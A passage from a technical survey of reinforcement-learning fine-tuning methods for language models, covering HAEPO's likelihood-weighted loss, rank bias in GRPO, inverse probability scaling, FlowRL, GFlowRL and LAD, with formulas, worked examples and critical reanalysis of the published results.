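| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 36.1% | 38.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
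| LiveCodeBench, medium problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.5% | 15.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Held-out prompts, Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 79.7% | Li, Oh and Li |
| Held-out prompts, Llama-3-8B | 73.1% | 72.4% | Li, Oh and Li |

The coding figures are the share of problems solved, and the others are win rates against a fixed set of responses. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the win rates on their two chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, more than XPO's lead on either.

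Their experiments also didn't follow the algorithm in the theorem. They drew both responses from the current policy, and they set α to 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the theoretical method works. Zhang and colleagues later compared sampling rules for DEPO. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for drawing one from the previous policy and one from the original reference model. They suggest that responses from the original model are often too easy to beat, which makes the comparisons less informative.

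DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 5.4 points above DPO, and 18.8% on the medium coding problems. On general knowledge, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 63.2% for DEPO and 63.1% for DPO. The exploration term of Li, Zhuang and colleagues improved on the strongest competing methods by 1.0% to 1.3% across three reasoning benchmarks.

GEB made a larger difference when good responses were rare. Li, Oh and Li removed about 5,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Average pass@16 over three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with three versions of GEB. On AIME 2025, pass@16 rose from 23.2% to as much as 29.5%. This fits the theory, since optimism should help most where passive sampling seldom finds a correct answer. But the three versions needed very different bonus coefficients, from 0.000005 to 50,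 and the experiment did not include XPO or the other optimistic methods.

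## HAEPO: weighting whole responses by their likelihood

DPO compares two recorded responses by their log-likelihoods. In *HAEPO* (History-Aggregated Exploratory Policy Optimization, 2025), Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues extend this comparison to a batch of newly sampled responses. They argue that the token-by-token updates of PPO and GRPO dilute the signal from long responses, and that giving each response a single weight encourages broader exploration. However, the weight depends on the response's likelihood under the current policy, and this mostly works against exploration.

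### From log-likelihoods to weights

For each of the M responses in a batch, HAEPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens to get the response log-likelihood:

L_k = Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

A softmax over the batch then turns these sums into weights:

w_k = exp(L_k) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

Since exp(L_k) is the probability of response k, its weight is its share of the combined probability of the M sampled responses.

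Trivedi and colleagues call this a Plackett–Luce softmax. The Plackett–Luce model is a standard model of choice and ranking. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026) traces it to Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975). Each item has a score, and the chance of choosing an item is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. To produce a full ranking, the model chooses a first item, removes it, and repeats the choice among the rest. HAEPO uses only the probability of being chosen first, with exp(L_k) as the score.

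The abstract describes the weights as proportional to the responses' returns, but the formula for w_k doesn't include the reward, so a wrong response can have the largest weight in the batch.

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, rank responses by reward instead. They show that DPO is the two-response case of a Plackett–Luce model over batches. Their method repeatedly draws a small group of stored responses, keeps those with the highest rewards and trains the model to imitate them. A rare correct response then has the same influence as a common one whenever both are kept. The method matched GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on questions that require a search engine.

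### The loss and its gradient

HAEPO's basic loss is the negative of the weighted reward, where R_k is the reward of response k:

L_orig = −Σ_k w_k R_k

Raising one weight necessarily lowers others, because the weights sum to 1. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇w_k = w_k ( ∇L_k − Σ_j w_j ∇L_j )

Substituting this into the loss and collecting the terms for each response, a step that reduces the loss pushes the log-likelihood of response k by

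w_k ( R_k − R̄ ), with R̄ = Σ_j w_j R_j

HAEPO thus compares each response's reward with a weighted average of the rewards, and multiplies the difference by the response's own weight. GRPO uses the plain average and doesn't multiply by a weight.

The full loss adds two regularisers:

L = −Σ_k w_k R_k + β Σ_k w_k log w_k + λ Σ_k w_k ( log w_k − log w_k^ref )

β is the entropy coefficient and λ is the KL coefficient. The middle term is −β times the entropy of the weights, H(w), so minimizing it spreads the weights out. The last term is λ times the KL divergence from the current weights to the weights a reference policy would give the same responses. The reference is a frozen copy of an earlier policy, such as the one before the last update, so the term limits the size of recent steps rather than tying the model to its state before reinforcement learning. If the reference is the policy that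 sampled the batch and the trainer takes one step per batch, the two sets of weights are equal and the term has no gradient.

Both regularisers act on M numbers per batch and not on next-token distributions. With all terms included, the push on L_k is

w_k [ ( R_k − R̄ ) − β ( log w_k + H(w) ) − λ ( D_k − D̄ ) ]

where D_k = log w_k − log w_k^ref and D̄ is its weighted average. The entropy part has the same form as the effect of a logit on next-token entropy, with responses in place of tokens.

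Equation 10 in the main text of *HAEPO* gives the entropy part of the gradient as β Σ_k w_k ∇log w_k, which incorrectly omits the factor log w_k. Each w_k ∇log w_k equals ∇w_k, and the weights always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the printed entropy term would have no effect. The appendix has the correct factor, 1 + log w_k. The error probably didn't affect the experiments, because Trivedi and colleagues checked the gradients that their software computes from the loss against numerical estimates and found differences below 10⁻¹⁰.

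### The two reward normalisations

HAEPO rescales each batch's rewards in one of two ways. Sum normalisation divides each reward by the sum of all rewards in the batch. Z-score normalisation subtracts the batch mean and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Trivedi and colleagues recommend sum normalisation for one-step tasks with frequent rewards and z-score normalisation for long tasks with rare rewards.

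Subtracting the mean does not change HAEPO's gradient. The weights sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every reward only adds a constant to the loss. Z-scores and sum normalisation therefore differ only in their divisor, which sets the strength of the reward term relative to the entropy and KL terms. In a batch of eight, z-scores make the reward term three times as strong as sum normalisation does when there is one success, and eight times as strong when there are four.

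The appendix compares z-scores with sum normalisation in two small tests. In the first, an agent had to choose "advance" five times in a row to earn a reward of 1. With z-scores, the average reward reached about 0.8 by the 100th update, and with sum normalisation it stalled at about 0.5. This may be because sum normalisation divides by a larger number as successes become more common, so the reward weakens relative to the regularisers. In the second test, an agent had to choose how many units to order before it knew the demand. Sum normalisation reached a profit of about 10, and z-scores reached about 7. Dividing by the batch total removes the absolute scale of the profits, although Trivedi and colleagues credit sum normalisation with preserving it.

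They also state that both schemes leave the expected gradient unchanged. This isn't true in general, because the divisor varies between batches and so gives some more influence than others. Both schemes also need a safeguard for batches in which every reward is zero.

### Four responses worked through

Suppose a batch has four responses with log-likelihoods of −3, −4, −5 and −6. The responses at −4 and −6 are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The weighted average reward is 0.269. For each response, the table shows how much the reward pushes its log-likelihood, how much the entropy term pushes it per unit of β, and its GRPO advantage.

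| Log-likelihood | Reward | Weight | Push from the reward | Push from entropy, per unit of β | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.644 | −0.173 | −0.327 | −1 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.237 | +0.173 | +0.117 | +1 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.087 | −0.023 | +0.130 | −1 |
| −6 | 1 | 0.032 | +0.023 | +0.080 | +1 |

The more likely correct response gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the push of the less likely one, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage. Using z-scores would double every push from the reward and sum normalisation would halve it, but neither would change the ratio.

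The entropy term doesn't correct this imbalance. It raises the correct response at −4 more than the one at −6, so no positive β makes their pushes equal. It also raises the wrong response at −5 more than either correct one, because it doesn't depend on reward. At β = 0.01, the value in the language model experiment, it barely changes the ratio, which is still about 7.3 with z-scored rewards.

The effect is stronger over many batches, because likely responses also appear more often. In the earlier example, with two correct responses at probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the policy samples the common one nine times as often, and HAEPO gives each copy of it nine times the weight in any batch that contains both. In a large batch, the common response therefore gets 81 times the total weight of the rare one, compared with nine times under an ordinary policy gradient. A response's total weight is then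 proportional to the square of its probability, as if HAEPO were training on samples from a sharpened version of the policy, at a temperature of 0.5.

Squaring also reduces the weight of methods that the model can word in many ways. Suppose half of the samples use one method with a fixed text, and the other half use a second method with a thousand equally likely wordings. Each sample of the first method is a thousand times as likely as any sample of the second, so the first method gets about 99.9% of the weight.

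HAEPO does help exploration in one way. When the most likely response is wrong, HAEPO pushes it down far more strongly than other wrong responses, so the model gives up a dominant mistake sooner. In the example, the wrong response at −3 loses 7.4 times as much as the one at −5. Most of the probability it loses, though, goes to the likelier of the two correct responses. *HAEPO* claims that the weighting amplifies rare successes, but the formula does the reverse when "rare" means unlikely under the policy.

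### Analysis: long, short and identical responses

The following three weaknesses are deductions from the formulas. Trivedi and colleagues did not test for them.

The softmax can leave almost no gradient when responses are long. For two responses, the gradient on the first one's log-likelihood is w₁w₂(R₁ − R₂). If the log-likelihoods are −100 and −120, the second response has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the gradient is also about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in size, whichever response is correct. GRPO would give them advantages of 1 and −1. The entropy term adds a gradient of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times β, which is too small to even out the weights. A gap of 20 nats is ordinary for long text. If every token were a 90–10 choice, the difference between the log-likelihoods of two 1,000-token responses would have a standard deviation of about 30 nats. For 30-token summaries it would be about 5 nats, which still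 corresponds to a 165-fold difference in weight. Training can continue because the Adam optimiser enlarges gradients that are consistently small, but the few batches in which the likelihoods are close would then dominate what the model learns.

A sum of log-probabilities also gives short responses more weight, because they have fewer terms. At 0.3 nats per token, a 20-token response has a log-likelihood of about −6 and a 40-token response about −12, so the shorter one gets about 400 times the weight. The model therefore learns mainly from the short responses in a batch and nearly ignores the long ones, including long correct solutions. This doesn't necessarily make it write shorter responses, since a short wrong response is also penalised more heavily. GSPO avoids this uneven weighting by dividing by length.

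Finally, the entropy term can't detect a complete collapse. If all four responses in a batch are identical, they have equal log-likelihoods and each gets a weight of 0.25. The entropy of the weights is then log 4, or 1.39 nats, the highest possible value. Suppose instead that the policy gives one response a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and a batch contains three copies of the first and one of the second. The weights then have an entropy of 1.12 nats, so by HAEPO's measure this batch is less varied than the one with four identical responses. The entropy term does raise the probability of the rare response in the mixed batch, but only about 4% of batches of four would contain that response.

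The KL term has the same weakness, because the reference policy also gives identical responses equal weights. Neither term changes if all the sampled responses become, say, 100 times less likely, because the weights stay the same. DPO has a similar weakness.

### What the unbiasedness proof covers

The appendix of *HAEPO* contains a proof that its gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The objective in the proof is the expected value of Σ_k R_k w_k over batches sampled from the policy. Changing the policy affects this in two ways, so the gradient has two parts:

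E[ Σ_k R_k ∇w_k ] + E[ ( Σ_k R_k w_k ) Σ_k ∇L_k ]

The first part comes from the change in the weights on a fixed batch, and the second from the change in which responses the policy samples. The estimator in the proof includes both parts and is unbiased. But differentiating the stated loss on a sampled batch gives only the first part, so the method as defined doesn't use the estimator that the proof covers. Estimating the KL penalty in the loss raises the same problem.

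If a batch has only one response, for example, its weight is always 1, so the first part is zero and HAEPO learns nothing. The second part, which HAEPO leaves out, is then the entire ordinary policy gradient. The problem shrinks as batches grow. If the batch is large and there are few possible responses, both parts have the same average, so leaving one out halves the step without changing its direction. Language model training is far from this case because each batch contains only a handful of samples from an enormous set of possible texts.

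Even the full gradient would not maximise the expected reward, because the objective weights responses twice by their likelihood. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) showed this for a loss of the same form in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Their example has three possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on a single parameter θ. The expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25. With two samples per batch, differentiating the loss leads to a θ of about 0.295, and maximising the loss's average over batches leads to about 0.32. The expected reward falls only slightly in this example, from 0.5625 at the optimum to 0.5605 at 0.295 and 0.558 at 0.32, but they note that a different choice of parameters could put the result arbitrarily far from the optimum.

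### The same loss in machine translation

The loss that Choshen and colleagues analysed comes from minimum risk training, a method for machine translation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, added the human translation and removed duplicates. They then weighted each translation by

Q_k = exp(c L_k) / Σ_j exp(c L_j)

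and minimised the weighted error. Setting c = 1 gives HAEPO's weights. *HAEPO* does not cite this work, although its basic loss is a special case of the earlier one. What it adds are the entropy and KL terms on the weights.

Translation quality depended heavily on the exponent c. On Chinese–English translation, c = 0.1 greatly reduced quality, c = 0.005 improved it consistently, and c = 0.0001 was worse than 0.005. At c = 0.005, a gap of 20 nats gives weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, so the two correct responses in the example above get nearly equal pushes. This best value is 1/200 of the one HAEPO implicitly uses. With it, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The same softmax arithmetic applies to current language models, although they are very different from the translation models of 2015.

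HAEPO sums over all sampled responses, including duplicates. Choshen and colleagues point out that keeping duplicates gives likely outputs extra weight, which may slow learning. Long responses are rarely identical, so this mainly affects short answers and policies that have already lost much of their variety.

A biased gradient can still perform well. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) compared minimum risk training with several versions of the plain policy gradient for adapting a translation model to a new kind of text, with BLEU as the reward. Minimum risk training raised the score from 20.4 to 27.1, while the plain policy gradient reached 22.6 and its best variant reached 24.9. The comparison isn't equal, because minimum risk training used five samples per sentence and the others used one. Minimum risk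 training also raised the average probability of the most likely token by 104%, compared with 89% for the plain policy gradient. This family of losses can therefore improve quality while making the policy less varied, even though HAEPO's name suggests more exploration.

### Bandits, random walks and CartPole

Trivedi and colleagues tested HAEPO on three small control problems before turning to language models. The first was a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. The bandit had 10, 20 or 30 arms, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. Over 5,000 picks and five random seeds, HAEPO reached low regret about as fast as PPO and DPO. The introduction to *HAEPO* says it converged faster with 30 arms, but the results section reports a similar speed. HAEPO's policy entropy stayed higher as the number of arms grew,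 and its regret fluctuated less. These differences can't be attributed to the response weights, because HAEPO also had an entropy term and the description of PPO mentions none.

In the random walk, an agent moves one step left or right up to 500 times and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches a target. HAEPO, PPO and DPO all came close to a perfect score within about 12 updates, and HAEPO took about 15% less time per update than PPO and 32% less than DPO. Trivedi and colleagues present the task as a hard problem with rare rewards and describe the target as 500 steps away. At that distance, an agent that moves at random would succeed with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and none of the methods could have learned. The plots give sizes of 10 and 20. If those are the distances to the target, a random agent reaches it within 500 steps about 65% or 37% of the time, respectively, and the problem requires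 little exploration.

PPO was the only baseline for HAEPO on CartPole, a classic test in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. PPO reached the maximum score in about 40 seconds and HAEPO in about 130, although HAEPO's learning curve was smoother and stayed at the maximum after reaching it. Without the entropy and KL regularisers, HAEPO took about 140 seconds and its score oscillated widely. This is the only test that separates the effect of the regularisers from that of the weights, and it suggests that the stability comes from the regularisers. It doesn't show which regulariser matters, because both were removed at once.

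HAEPO may have been slow here because it sums log-probabilities. In CartPole, an attempt earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so better attempts are longer. An untrained policy chooses left or right about equally often, which adds about −0.69 to the log-likelihood at each step. A 40-step attempt therefore has about a millionth the weight of a 20-step attempt, so the best attempts in a batch contribute almost nothing.

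### The summarisation test

The language model experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. Trivedi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, first on 1,000 supervised examples and then with 1,000 reinforcement learning updates at a batch size of four. The reward combined word overlap, similarity of meaning and closeness in length. They compared HAEPO with GRPO and DPO, but not with PPO. Forty people rated the summaries from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which method had produced each one.

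| Measure | HAEPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.8 | 3.5 ± 0.2 |
| Rating, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |
| Training time, Qwen | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Peak GPU memory, Qwen | 28 GB | 38 GB | 26 GB |

HAEPO had the highest average rating on both models, but the evidence is weak. The questionnaire had two Reddit posts with six summaries each, one for every combination of method and model. Eight people answered it for each seed, so each average comes from about 80 ratings of no more than ten summaries. The raters were recruited through social media and acquaintances of acquaintances. *HAEPO* also reports three training seeds in one place and five in another.

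It is unclear whether the ± values describe the spread between seeds or between raters. If they describe the spread across five seeds, HAEPO's lead over GRPO is about one standard error on Llama and half a standard error on Qwen. If they describe the spread across 40 independent raters, the lead on Llama is about three standard errors. But people who rated the same few summaries don't provide independent evidence about the training method.

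The published questionnaire shows how much can depend on a single summary. Raters objected to profanity in GRPO's summaries, but the questionnaire's example is a phrase the model took from the post. The Qwen summaries of that post from HAEPO and GRPO were identical except that GRPO's began with "My". In HAEPO's Qwen summary of the other post, the writer dislikes reading, although the writer had enjoyed both books.

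GRPO used the same entropy and KL coefficients as HAEPO, 0.01 each, but these settings aren't equivalent. HAEPO's entropy coefficient multiplies the entropy of four weights, which is at most 1.39 nats, while a token-level bonus applies to every choice from the full vocabulary, where 0.01 can already be harmful. Tuning the coefficients separately would have made the comparison fairer to GRPO. *HAEPO* also doesn't specify whether the four responses in a batch answered the same post. If they didn't, the weights would favour posts whose summaries are easy to predict, regardless of how those summaries compare with others of the same post.

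The savings in time and memory may come more from the software than from the method. Both HAEPO and GRPO need sampled responses and their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference, and HAEPO's softmax over four numbers adds almost no computation. One possible source of the difference is that HAEPO avoids calculating entropy over the whole vocabulary at every token.

The experiment also didn't measure exploration. It doesn't report policy entropy, the variety of the summaries, or the best score within several attempts. Short summaries suit HAEPO best, because its weights become more extreme as responses get longer. A stronger test would use long solutions to mathematics problems and compare HAEPO with the same method using equal weights.

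Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The best values of β and λ vary between tasks, ranging from 0.00005 to 0.1 in their experiments. They did not test problems longer than about 1,000 steps or problems with multiple agents, and limited GPU memory kept them from running the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. They also note that large batches require extra computation.

No independent replication of HAEPO or follow-up to it appears to have been published by December 2026. *The GRPO Family*, by Xie, Shi and colleagues, lists more than 20 variants of GRPO, including several designed for exploration, but not HAEPO.

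## Weights that favour unlikely or varied correct responses

HAEPO gives the largest weights to responses that the policy already finds likely. Other methods try to do the reverse, either by rewarding unlikely correct responses more or by training the policy towards a more varied target distribution.

### Rank bias in GRPO

GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, but their probabilities don't rise equally. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured this effect in theorem proving, where a model writes proofs in the formal language Lean and a program checks them. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open proof-writing model, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model solved substantially more than the original model when allowed 1 to 16 attempts per theorem (pass@1 to pass@16), but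 fewer when allowed several hundred.

To find out why, they ranked the sampled proofs for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the starting model. Then they checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The proofs that were most likely at the start often had, but the least likely almost never had. They call this rank bias.

Making rare proofs more likely helps most when the model gets many attempts. Suppose training makes every correct response 20% more likely. For a theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts on average, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%. A theorem that it proves half the time gains almost nothing at 512 attempts, because success was already almost certain.

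A small artificial task showed the same bias. A two-layer network takes ten numbers as input and picks one of 128 actions, each with its own hidden list of ten numbers. The action earns a reward of 1 if the dot product of the two lists is at least 1. After 200 steps of GRPO, pass rates at that threshold had improved. But when He and colleagues raised the test threshold to 4 or 5 to count only the best actions, pass@32 fell during training. The policy had come to favour actions that met the training threshold and became less likely to choose better ones that earned the same reward.

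### The unlikeliness reward

The proposed remedy lowers the reward of correct responses that are already likely:

r_i = R_i ( 1 − β_rank (G − rank_i) / G )

R_i is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and rank_i runs from 0 for the most likely response in the group to G − 1 for the least likely. With 32 responses and β_rank = 0.25, a correct response receives a reward between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on its rank. The trainer still skips groups in which every proof is valid or every proof is invalid.

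A correct response can lose probability when nearly the whole group is correct, although He and colleagues state that correctness still decides whether a response gains or loses probability. With 31 valid proofs out of 32, the average reward is about 0.84, so if the most likely proof is valid, its reward of 0.75 gives it an advantage of about −0.56. A valid proof's advantage can turn negative once about 28 of the 32 proofs are valid. At lower success rates the correction is mild, since the least likely correct response gets at most a third more reward than the most likely one. This difference may explain why the number of distinct proofs first fell in one run and later recovered.

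He and colleagues found that taking more passes over each batch was a second remedy. The first pass pushes likely responses past the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so later passes act mainly on unlikely ones. Two passes doubled the time for each policy update from 70 to 140 seconds, and four made training unstable. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that entropy was lower after four updates per batch than after one. But they measured token entropy in long mathematical solutions, whereas He and colleagues counted distinct proofs of at most 512 tokens.

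During training, plain GRPO solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems, compared with 7,707 for the untrained model. GRPO with two passes solved 8,008, and adding the unlikeliness reward raised this to 8,065. Both two-pass runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.02. In a separate run, the stronger KL penalty alone stopped pass@N from deteriorating but barely improved on the untrained model. In the cleanest comparison, between the two-pass runs with and without the unlikeliness reward, the reward added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the 9,600.

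A larger run brought the model's performance close to that of the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. On miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems, pass@128 was 50.6% for the new model, 51.2% for DeepSeek's and 49.2% for the starting model. On the held-out theorems, the figures were 88.8%, 87.5% and 83.1%, in the same order.

### How equal outcomes drift apart

He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes rank bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a mechanism that operates even when exploration is ample. Let each possible outcome i have its own logit z_i, probability p_i and reward r_i. As with single tokens, following the gradient of expected reward changes the logit at the rate p_i a_i, where a_i is the outcome's advantage. The log-odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

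d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so when that advantage is positive, the more likely outcome gains more probability because the policy samples it more often.

If the only two outcomes are both correct, their advantages are zero and nothing moves. Drift requires some wrong outcomes. When these have a combined probability of q, the average reward is 1 − q and each correct outcome has an advantage of q, which gives

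d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = q (p₁ − p₂)

The earlier pair of correct responses had probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. If all wrong responses are treated as one outcome, dividing the rate of change of z₁ by that of z₂ gives dz₁/dz₂ = e^(z₁ − z₂), so e^(−z₂) − e^(−z₁) stays constant during training. The odds between the two correct responses therefore grow from 9 to 1 at the start to about 25 to 1 when accuracy reaches 50%, and to about 238 to 1 at 99%. The rarer response's probability first rises to about 0.019 and then falls to 0.004, less than half its starting value, although the response earned the full reward every time.

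The paper concludes that collapse is exponential and inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimiser, but its equation supports a weaker claim. Advantages shrink as accuracy rises, so the drift slows down. The drift also depends on the optimiser, since the natural policy gradient removes the factor p_i and so leaves the odds between equally rewarded outcomes unchanged. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards nine to one. Plain gradient steps do produce the feedback loop, but maximising expected reward doesn't necessarily do so.

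### Inverse probability scaling

The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability, r_i / p_i. The trainer treats p_i as a constant when differentiating. This cancels the factor that favours common outcomes, and the logits follow

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k

The probabilities stop changing when p_i = r_i / Σ_k r_k, so the target is proportional to reward. In the example, each of the two correct responses ends at 0.5. At the start, the log-odds of the more likely correct response relative to the other fall at a rate of 0.16, whereas under ordinary expected reward they rise at 0.072.

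The same update follows from maximising Σ_i r_i log p_i, which is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. Small differences in reward therefore produce small differences in probability. Two outcomes with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 end with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, whereas a KL penalty with β = 0.01 would favour the first by 22,000 to 1. Partial credit is a problem, however, because a thousand poor outcomes that each earn 0.01 would together receive ten times as much probability as one correct outcome.

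Dividing by small probabilities also makes training noisy. An outcome with p = 0.01 is absent from most groups, but when it appears it brings a reward of 100. Its contribution per draw has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, compared with a variance of about 0.01 for the unscaled reward. IPS-GRPO, the practical version, limits this by estimating p from the group:

r̃_i = r_i / max( p̂_i , ε )

Here p̂_i is the share of responses in the group that reached the same outcome. In a group of 16, an outcome reached only once has a share of 1/16, so a reward can grow at most 16-fold. Setting ε = 0.2 lowers that limit to 5-fold.

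The limit removes part of the correction. If every correct outcome has a share below 0.2, all their rewards grow by the same factor. GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO. The same happens when the trainer counts every long response as a separate outcome, or when a problem has only one correct answer, such as 408, so IPS-GRPO would not encourage different ways of reaching that answer. It can help only when the trainer recognises several distinct correct outcomes and some are already common.

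The main tests suit these conditions. HypoSpace is a benchmark in which a model must propose many hypotheses consistent with the same data. Gemma 3 4B was tested on causal graphs, block structures and Boolean expressions. The table shows the share of all valid answers that each method found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
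| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

In a molecule-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method.

These gains are large but depend on the settings. With ε = 0.2 on the causal graphs, recovery was 17.6% for groups of 4, 42.0% for 8, 43.9% for 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64. The paper describes a clear trade-off between bias and variance, which doesn't explain the dip at 32. In a separate grid test, the policy reached both equally rewarded outcomes but used only a few of the possible routes to each.

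### FlowRL and its normalising term

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also replace reward maximisation with a target distribution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( β r(y) )

In this formula β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the coefficient in the KL-penalised objective. The target is otherwise the same as the optimum under a KL penalty. FlowRL sets β = 15, which corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 0.067 before the changes described below.

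What differs is the loss. FlowRL uses trajectory balance, which comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of models that learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward:

L_TB = ( log Z_φ(x) + log π_θ(y | x) − β r(y) − log π_ref(y | x) )²

If the bracket is zero for every response, rearranging it gives the target, with Z_φ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. FlowRL can't compute that constant exactly, so it trains a three-layer network to predict log Z_φ from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the response length, because the gradients otherwise explode on long responses. They also normalise rewards within each group and use clipped ratios to correct for samples from an older policy.

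On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. With the 32B model, the averages were 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. A language model judge also rated FlowRL's solutions as the most varied. In a later comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with a raised clipping limit, FlowRL and GRPO both averaged 37.3%, so the advantage may depend on the training recipe.

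### Why GFlowRL drops the network

For responses of equal length, the normalising term log Z_φ has no effect on the average update. The gradient of the squared loss is twice the bracket times ∇ log π_θ, and ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over fresh samples. The term therefore acts as a baseline and changes only how noisy the update is.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the network's output with random numbers. The 7B model's average accuracy was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the trained network. They conclude that the network contributes almost nothing, but the 32B model scored 44.7% with random numbers and 48.4% with the network. The stronger argument against the network is instability. In a FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded one million at 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's stayed below 7.

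GFlowRL, released in July 2026, estimates the term from the responses that the trainer has already sampled:

log Z ≈ (1/G) Σ_i [ β r_i + log π_ref(y_i | x) − log π_old(y_i | x) ]

At the optimum, every bracket in this sum equals log Z. Subtracting a group average is similar to what GRPO does with rewards and needs no extra network. As printed, the estimate uses log-probabilities of whole responses while the loss uses per-token averages, so the estimate centres the loss properly only if the software puts both on the same scale.

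GFlowRL reached 40.9% on the 7B model and 50.4% on the 32B model. It also clips the bracketed term in the loss so that unusual responses can't dominate an update. Without clipping, the 7B score was 37.0%, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of the 5.3-point lead over FlowRL. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, GFlowRL scored 83.4% and GRPO 82.4%, while FlowRL failed to converge.

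Dividing by length also changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that it becomes

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( |y| ( β r(y) − log Z ) )

If the two correct responses in the example have the same length, they still end at 0.9 and 0.1. But if the common one has 1,000 tokens and the rare one has 2,000, the formula gives 0.58 and 0.42. If the rare one has 500 tokens, the formula gives 0.97 and 0.03. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary little within a group, but a different way of solving the problem may well need a solution of a different length.

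### Learning Advantage Distributions and entropy-guided weights

Learning Advantage Distributions, from Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, measures change from the policy that sampled the batch, not from a frozen reference. The target is π_old(y | x) exp(A/η), rescaled to sum to 1, where η controls how far one round can move the policy. The loss is

L_LAD = E_(y∼π_old) [ e^(A/η) f( ρ e^(−A/η) ) ]

where ρ is the probability ratio of the whole response and f is a convex function that defines the measure of mismatch. The main experiments use the one for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The push on a response weakens as its ratio approaches the target, so the loss works like a gradual form of clipping.

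In the example, GRPO's advantages are 3 for correct responses and −0.33 for wrong ones. With η = 1, the target after one round gives the two correct responses probabilities of 0.68 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. But the next round starts from the new policy, so if sampling noise has removed a response, nothing restores it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, LAD averaged 40.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for KL-Cov, 38.3% for Clip-Cov, and 37.3% for both GRPO and FlowRL. LAD's Pass@32 was 65.8%, compared with 63.1% for FlowRL. A language model judge scored the diversity of solutions at 2.58 for LAD, 2.38 for FlowRL, and 2.04 for GRPO. Li and Li tested only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

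Vanlioglu (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Sequence Weighting for Efficient Exploration in RL-Based LLM Fine-Tuning*, multiplies each response's advantage by a softmax weight:

w_(i,t) = exp( (A_(i,t) + α H_(i,t)) / P ) / Σ_j exp( (A_(j,t) + α H_(j,t)) / P )

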